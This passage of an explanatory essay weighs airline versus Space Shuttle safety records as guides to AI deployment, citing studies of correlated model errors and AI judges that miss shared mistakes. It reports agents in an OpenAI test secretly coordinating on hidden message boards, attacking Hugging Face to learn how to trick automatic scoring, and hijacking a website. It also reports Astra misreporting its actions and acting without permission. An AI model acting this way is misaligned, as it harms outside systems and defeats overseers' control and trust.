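When two models both answered a question wrong on the smaller leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed 33% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they had different makers and designs.

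Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. But the reason both models are wrong hardly matters to a company that wants a second opinion.

Newer studies also find that different models often make similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, although the models may have seen some of the outcomes during training.

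*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how each pair was related. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent voters of similar accuracy.

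Other researchers have calculated effective numbers for panels of models doing practical work. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product data for online shops, and *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to sort software. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of one model with different models.

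| Study | Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 10 copies of one small model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | 10 agents using different small models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judges from several families | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 5 models | about 0.52 | 1.6 |

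These numbers depend on the task, and people also make similar mistakes. By the same measure, Kohli got 5.8 for the human annotators. Using different models helps, but much less than the number of models suggests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting developers or model families can overstate how different the models are.

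### Why copies of one model agree so often

Begin and colleagues ran a simulated betting market in which copies of a small Llama model bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. Adding copies didn't improve accuracy. Ten copies betting together were right 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy. The effective number of independent bettors among forty copies was only about 1.5.

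They traced part of the correlation to preference training, in which a developer trains a model to favour the kinds of answers that people or other models rated more highly. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion weights, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. It also made both models more accurate. Because the questions dealt with misconceptions that are common in training data, the correlations may be higher than they would be on other subjects.

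Using 0.70 as the correlation between ordinary conversations would be a mistake, because Begin and colleagues gave all the copies the same questions, whereas one user may ask about tax and another about a rash. But when many people ask the same thing, as in the drug recall example, their conversations have much more in common.

The average correlation can also be low even when the correlation for one group is high. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) distinguishes AI judges that fail together in general from those that fail together on one vulnerable subgroup. Three models might make different mistakes in English but all misunderstand the same Welsh word. A company that tested them mostly in English would conclude that they were a good check on one another.

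Correlated errors are a particular problem when a developer uses one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. This overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers. A checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's might miss 100 of those answers. If the checker shares the model's misunderstanding in 600 cases, it will catch at most 400 of the errors, and the developer will think the model is much better than it is.

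### The case for using the same model

Monoculture is not always worse. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real CVs and job descriptions, first assuming that 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% had none, although some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

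The results changed when each firm could hire only one person. Firms that shared a model made offers to the same applicants, who could choose the job they liked best. Everyone else got the jobs those applicants had turned down. On average, the people who found work ended up with jobs they preferred, as an earlier theory had predicted.

In the simulated markets that used language models, firms hired the best-qualified people when they used the latest models. These models were more accurate than models picked at random, but their mistakes were more alike. The Colombian vote similarly shows that adding a weaker model for variety can do more harm than good.

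### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In all these examples, the copies fail together because they are alike or because the same thing happens to them, not because one influences another. A damaged O-ring on one shuttle doesn't damage the O-rings on the others, and neither safety record shows what happens when machines can influence each other.

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could attack software. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal system.

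According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and about 700 agents eventually took part. METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how OpenAI's automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it.

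The agents had a shared reason to cheat, because some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

But the agents also influenced one another. One of them sent hundreds of assignments and, while it was active, accounted for about 10% of all assignments on the board. Agents that received work often passed parts of it on. Some recruited agents that had little time left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own results but help the group.

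METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90% quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. We can't attribute all of this to influence. Agents running on the same model and facing similar problems might have made the same choice on their own, and those that spent hours on the board may have been the most inclined to cheat. But METR judged that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability was unlikely to reach.

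### Who noticed first?

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its agents on 19 July, and staff linked the agents to the attack on 20 July.

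OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to agents using an earlier message board during the same kind of test, but the people on call said there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought down an internal system, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI closed the system, added protections and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents had a new message board by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

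OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it gives customers, to measure what the models could do. In later experiments, it found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The breach is therefore poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would do something similar, but better evidence about agents inside an AI company, where such safeguards may be missing.

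### Why testing one agent at a time is not enough

If 1 agent in 10,000 will start a message board, a test with 100 agents will probably not include one. Testing 30,000 agents one after another wouldn't be enough either, because if an agent left a message, no other agent would be there to answer it.

How far the problem spreads depends on how many other agents each participant recruits on average. If the average is 0.5, the group will grow to about two, including the agent that started it. At 0.9 it will grow to about ten, and at 0.99 to about 100. Above 1, the group can keep growing until there are no agents left to recruit.

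This makes a good record less reassuring. A company might run small groups of agents for a year and see only minor trouble because the agents rarely meet. If it then gives them a shared workspace, the average could rise from 0.5 to 1.1 without any change to the model. The earlier tasks would still be evidence of how one agent behaves, but would help little in predicting what thousands would do together.

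Contact between agents isn't always harmful. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through a dedicated tool. Such a tool lets staff see which agents are talking to each other and cut the connection if necessary. If a company allows it, agents could also use the tool to warn one another about a dangerous file or a broken task.

### One repair for every copy

When copies are identical, a fault in one spreads to all of them, but it is also easier to repair. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and stopped the test. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work using that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. Finding and correcting 1,200 agents with different faults would have taken much longer. Even so, on 29 July OpenAI found one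 more version from the family still running.

An order to stop using every copy can take effect long before anyone has a repair. Regulators grounded the MAX within days, but the FAA didn't let it fly again for about 20 months. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but by then many computers could no longer stay on long enough to download a correction, and people had to repair them by hand.

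Sharing a model can also reduce the total harm from a fault. Suppose it always takes 100 bad outcomes for people to recognise and fix a fault. Ten hospitals using the same model would have 100 bad outcomes between them, but if each used a different model with its own fault, there could be 1,000.

The hospitals would have the opposite problem if the shared model suddenly failed in all ten at once. If each hospital used a different model and one failed, the other nine might still be able to treat patients and take in some from the tenth. The hospitals could get some of the benefits of both arrangements by sharing one model for everyday work and keeping a different system for the most urgent tasks, such as checking doses. The second system would also have to make different mistakes from the first. The hospitals could test this by giving both systems the same difficult cases and counting how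 often both get the dose wrong.

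## Which reference class fits which kind of AI deployment

The airlines' record supports an argument for releasing AI models early, and the shuttle's supports an argument for waiting. The airline argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system goes through many comparable trials.
2. A single failure is survivable, so people can correct its cause and carry on.
3. People notice the failures.
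4. What they learn still applies to the next version.
5. Therefore, deploying AI gradually makes it safer.

The shuttle argument starts from the worst failures:

1. Some failures are not survivable.
2. Safe trials reveal little about the conditions that produce those failures.
3. Such conditions arise rarely, so a long clean record may not include any.
4. Therefore, developers must show that a system is safe before they deploy it.

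The airline argument depends on all four of its premises being true. If each independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%. But the airline and Shuttle arguments can both be sound if they concern different failures. For example, an airline can learn how many suitcases it loses by operating flights, but it has to know that the wings will stay on before the first flight.

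### The case for releasing early

OpenAI has been making a version of the airline argument since at least 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published that year, it said it wanted to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, by deploying weaker versions first. OpenAI argued that this would avoid situations in which there is only "one shot to get it right" and give governments and the public time to adapt while the stakes were fairly low. It added that it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits, but didn't say how anyone would recognise that point.

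OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. It had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, so it treated weak systems with great caution and at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expected a continuous series of steadily more useful systems. In that case, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. This relies on the premise that lessons carry forward, which OpenAI accepted only in part, warning that insights from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

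Whether gradual deployment is safer can depend on how much the lessons from earlier systems reduce the risk of later ones. Suppose a company could build a very powerful system immediately, with a 10% chance of a disaster nobody survives, or first release ten weaker systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a disaster. If the lessons from the weaker systems cut the final system's risk to 5%, the total risk of the gradual route is about 6%, clearly better than 10%. If they cut the final system's risk only to 9.5%, the total is 10.4%, and the company would have done better to skip the weaker releases. The two routes are equally risky when the lessons cut the final system's risk to about 9.1%.

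Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, also objected to the 2025 post because he thought it subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Even if all four airline premises are true, they show only that people learn from gradual deployment, which doesn't justify releasing a model just because nobody has proved it dangerous.

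### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that some failures are not survivable. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, but the top rung makes the ladder explode and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. Yudkowsky had written in a 2023 *Time* article, excerpted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that if the first try at superhuman AI goes wrong, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead."

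This argument holds even if models improve in tiny steps. A comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* distinguishes the time before a critical point, when people can observe failures and learn from them, from the time after it, when "failure kills the observer." Some model will still be the first that could defeat human efforts to stop it, and the evidence that it is safe will have to come from earlier models that lacked that ability.

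*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses space probes to illustrate the problem. NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in 1992 and lost contact with it three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked through a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. If so, 11 months without an explosion were no evidence that the restart would be safe, because the vapours were building up all that time.

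Critics reply that Yudkowsky conflates being unable to retry after a fatal failure with being unable to experiment beforehand. A commenter on *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* says the argument depends entirely on confusing the two. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the same complaint in a passage quoted under *Irretrievability*, and expects researchers to learn a lot from trial and error. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* gives the Moon landing as an example of a difficult task that worked the first time. NASA had practised in less dangerous settings that were similar enough to teach it what it needed to know.

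So the two sides disagree mainly about the shuttle argument's second premise, that safe trials reveal little. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model would try to seize control if it had a real opportunity. If such a model would behave perfectly whenever it had no opportunity, we would see good behaviour either way, and the probability would stay at 10% however many trials we ran. But suppose the dangerous model would give itself away once in a million trials, in a way people would notice. The probability would then fall to about 4% after a million clean trials, and to about 1 in 200,000 after ten million.

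Christiano's optimism makes sense if dangerous models leave such traces; otherwise, Yudkowsky's pessimism does. Models can often recognise tests, which is a reason to worry, but a model that recognises a test isn't necessarily hiding a plan. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: what will happen before the first superhuman system, how hard it is to make AI share human aims, and whether an AI that didn't share them could overthrow humanity.

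Some people fear an AI failure that kills everyone, and neither flight record contains a failure of that kind. Higgins counts about 185,000 deaths in civilian aviation accidents, but investigators were always there afterwards to study the wreckage. NASA survived both shuttle disasters, which killed their crews, and returned to flight with a safer vehicle each time. A failure that killed everyone would leave no one to investigate it, so we can't use past flights to estimate how likely one is. At most, the shuttle record can show how an organization comes to underestimate a danger.

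### Authors who reject the choice

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. They want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them. They therefore accept the assumption behind the airline comparison, that failures are survivable, and would spend money to make them so.

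Their argument is most convincing for hospitals, banks and other organizations that adopt new technology slowly. It is less convincing for AI companies, which can use a model for their own research months before anyone else has access to it.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that AI is too new for ordinary safety science. They studied disasters including Challenger, Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, and argue that people knew about the hazards beforehand but organizations failed to act. If they are right, the shuttle argument's second premise is wrong about the shuttle itself, because the burned O-rings from its safe flights were strong evidence of the danger.

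Their view also weakens the airline argument, since noticing a failure doesn't help if nobody with authority responds. But hindsight may make the warnings look clearer than they were. A large organization always has people worrying about something, and after a disaster it is easy to find someone who worried about the right thing. Kroll and colleagues also decline to discuss hypothetical future AI, so they don't answer Yudkowsky and Soares on the most extreme failures.

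*Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer, accepts the shuttle argument and adopts Feynman's condition for trusting past success, a complete understanding of the problem. It argues that nobody understands general-purpose AI models that well, and recommends investing in designs that developers can prove safe. It also praises SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy began in 1963, after losing the submarine *Thresher*, to keep hulls watertight. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under the programme. In 1968 it lost *Scorpion*, which it had left uncertified because of schedule pressure.

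SUBSAFE is good evidence that an organization can demand proof of safety in advance and still operate dangerous machines. But its engineers know what the hull has to do and how deep the submarine will go, whereas nobody could write an equally short description of what a chatbot must never do.

Higgins, who wants an AI version of the airlines' safety team, accepts that AI has plenty of trials. He thinks the industry still has to organize how it notices failures and shares the lessons. Early pilots sometimes forgot to lower the landing gear, and manufacturers added a warning system only after accidents. His plan would find such hazards sooner if warning signs appeared first, but he doesn't claim it would be enough for every hazard.

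### Can anyone show safety beforehand?

If safe trials reveal little about the worst failures, as in the shuttle argument, it is hard to see what evidence could show that a system is safe before anyone deploys it. Yudkowsky accepts this and says people should stop building such systems. Others hope a safety case will be enough, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

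OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for its successes. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a full safety case, but admits it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

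The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn summarises OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The team describes how it trains the model to behave and how it confines and monitors it. Another employee then writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the team must reply. Each of the senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. A run stops automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time.

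The dissent is a sensible response to Challenger's last launch, when managers overruled engineers who objected. But managers hold the vetoes, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He wants the company to count an attempted breach as an incident even when its defences stop the attempt. He thinks the guidelines would be a big improvement, though not a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

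OpenAI had already tried a compromise in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it held back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. The smaller runs let it practise in a less dangerous setting, as NASA did before the Moon landing. They help only if models from small runs misbehave in the same ways as models from large ones.

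By November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, were arguing that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI had come to accept the shuttle argument's conclusion for its most powerful future models, while keeping the airline argument for its existing ones.

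### Four kinds of deployment

A developer can accept both arguments because "AI deployment" covers very different activities. The table rates four of them on the conditions the two arguments depend on. Carry-over is how well earlier experience applies, and correlation is how likely copies are to fail together.

| Deployment | Comparable trials | Survivability | Visibility of failures | Carry-over | Correlation | Nearer record |
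|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to a chatbot | Very many | High for the service, lower for some users | Mixed | High, if measurements confirm it | High after full release | Airlines |
| Public release of a new model | Many conversations, few releases | High for most faults, if the developer keeps the weights | Mixed | Partial | High | Airlines for common faults, shuttle for rare and severe ones |
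| Agent acting on outside systems | Many tasks, few alike | Depends on what it can reach | Low without good logs | Low when its tools or access change | High, and agents can influence one another | Shuttle, unless its access is narrow |
| Internal use of an unreleased model | Few | Unknown for the most capable models | Good for staff who monitor it, poor for outsiders | Partial | High | Shuttle |

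**A small change to a chatbot.** Suppose a developer changes a chatbot's instructions to make its answers shorter. The model stays the same, so most of its past conversations are still comparable, and millions of new ones follow within a day. If people dislike the short answers, the developer can restore the old instructions. But some failures are hard to notice, because a short answer might leave out a warning about a medicine without the user knowing. Once the change reaches all users, anyone who asks about that medicine may miss the same warning. A staged rollout limits how many people are affected at first.

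Much of an AI system's safety record carries over when the system changes, but not automatically. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an auditor's conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the software and users change their behaviour. It proposes that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when an assumption no longer holds. A developer could apply the same rule to its own records. If it instructed a system to give shorter answers, the system's good record on questions about medicines would lapse until the developer had rerun some of those questions with the new instructions.

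**A new model's public release** produces many conversations, but there are few earlier releases to compare it with. Some faults are easy to notice because users complain about them. Others are harder to notice because users welcome them, as many seemed to welcome GPT-4o's flattery. Every copy of the model shares any fault left by training, but a developer that keeps the weights private can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did.

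The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a safety record carries over only partly from one model to the next. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Astra was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, which would keep most of what it had built but could again change the behaviour that matters for safety.

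**An agent acting on outside systems.** One agent may book meetings while another, running on the same model, manages a company's servers. A year of correctly booked meetings says little about how the second agent will behave, so there are far fewer comparable trials than tasks. Whether an error is survivable depends on what the agent can access. A person can cancel a wrongly booked meeting, but deleted records may be gone for good. When a company gives an agent a new tool, the agent can fail in new ways, so its earlier record is a poor guide. Copies of a model share its faults, and they can also pass bad ideas to each other, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board.

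Failures can also stay hidden for a long time. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate without permission. They had also taken over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board. Company officials had known about the German site for weeks without telling the public. The airline premise that people notice failures held inside OpenAI in this case, but other companies running similar agents could not learn from the incident.

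An agent with narrow access is closer to commercial aviation than to the Space Shuttle. If it can only read a calendar and suggest a time, and a person confirms each meeting, its failures are mild enough to correct, and they happen often enough for people to count them.

**Internal use of an unreleased model.** A company's staff make far fewer requests than the public, so there are few comparable trials, but the company can still learn from them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few employees a model that could work on a problem for a long time. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. The company took the experience as support for iterative deployment.

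The experience does fit the airline argument on a small scale, because staff noticed the failures and used what they learned. But OpenAI could be sure the failures were survivable only after they had happened, and a more capable model might do something worse on its first day. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if a company never deploys it externally. A very capable model used inside an AI company could damage the company's safeguards or help build a successor with the same faults. Nobody has experience of failures like that, so the table lists survivability as unknown.

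OpenAI treats research, internal use and public use as separate stages, with a safety review before each move to the next. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it trains frontier models with no live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. With each stage, safety depends less on confinement and more on the model's good behaviour. A good record in research is weak evidence of safety in public use, because the model had little opportunity to do harm.

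Monitoring helps staff see what AI agents are doing, but staff also have to respond quickly. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its software detecting a possible serious breach. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If 1,000 agents each take one action a minute, they could take 60,000 actions in that hour. Because they would all run on the same model, they might all make the same mistake.

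### Choosing the convenient record

A sceptic might say that this sorting comes too late, because people have already picked the record that supports what they want. OpenAI, which earns money from releases, argues that releases make AI safer, while Yudkowsky, who wants the work to stop, writes about exploding space probes. Both may be sincere, but their aims probably influenced which examples they chose.

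Kroll and colleagues describe a case with terrible consequences. When Boeing added the MCAS software to the 737 MAX, it told regulators that the software's success in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of safety. MCAS worked differently in the MAX in important ways, even though the tanker sounded like a close match because Boeing had also made it and it had a real record. Boeing did not tell pilots about these differences.

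One remedy is to set the conditions a reference class must meet before choosing one. Regulators could have listed the conditions for counting another aircraft's record: the same sensors, the same power over the controls, and pilots with the same information. They could then have asked Boeing about each. The tanker's record would have failed at least the condition on pilots' information.

The remedy is imperfect because someone still has to choose the conditions and decide how strictly to apply them. If each of the five conditions in the table has two defensible cut-offs, there are 32 ways to score a deployment. Someone who tries them all can probably find one that gives the answer they want. Writing down the cut-offs in advance leaves only one way to score the deployment.

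A developer that writes rules for sorting agents into the airline or shuttle class could check itself by using them to score a rival's model. If the rules put the rival's agent in the shuttle class and the developer's own in the airline class, it should be able to name the condition on which the two agents differ. It could also say beforehand what would change its mind. For example, it might treat an agent like an airliner until the agent enters one system without permission, and then require a safety case.

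OpenAI's 2023 promise to change its plans if the balance shifted had no such trigger. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one in November 2026. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026), he wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can better monitor and understand AI behaviour. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text and is lower for better models. For example, a model that gives every correct next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8.

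A numerical limit that applies to everyone is harder to interpret in one's own favor than a choice between the airline and Shuttle comparisons. But Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be, and a company's position in the race could easily influence its answer. OpenAI told its rivals that pausing in September had hurt its competitive position, and gave this as a reason for common limits. Perplexity also measures capability, not danger. Two models with the same perplexity could behave very differently if only one had access to a bank's payment system.

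### What nuclear power and medicines would add

Nuclear power is another possible reference class. It has few reactors and potentially terrible accidents, which can harm people who never agreed to take the risk. In that respect it resembles an unreleased AI model more closely than an airliner does. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, notes that nuclear companies regularly do extensive risk assessments. He thinks AI risks are too poorly understood for that yet, and that the research could take decades to mature.

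Karnofsky suggests applying early release to safety rules too. A company would publish a rough promise to add certain safeguards if its models reach a certain capability, then revise the promise as problems appear. This applies the airline argument to rules and has the same weakness, because a bad rule can be revised only if the company survives the failure that reveals it was bad.

Medicines would add a long history of products that affect each user differently, which neither commercial aviation nor the Shuttle offers. Researchers compare patients who take a drug with patients who don't, first in small groups and then in larger ones, and doctors keep reporting side effects after the drug goes on sale. Ansari's proposals for governing AI systems in use draw on this kind of monitoring and on aviation reporting. Such monitoring suits chatbots well because harm from bad advice, like side effects,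 may appear months later and only in some people.

A drug trial is informative only because the tablet stays the same afterwards. A manufacturer that changed the active ingredient every few months would have to run a new trial each time.
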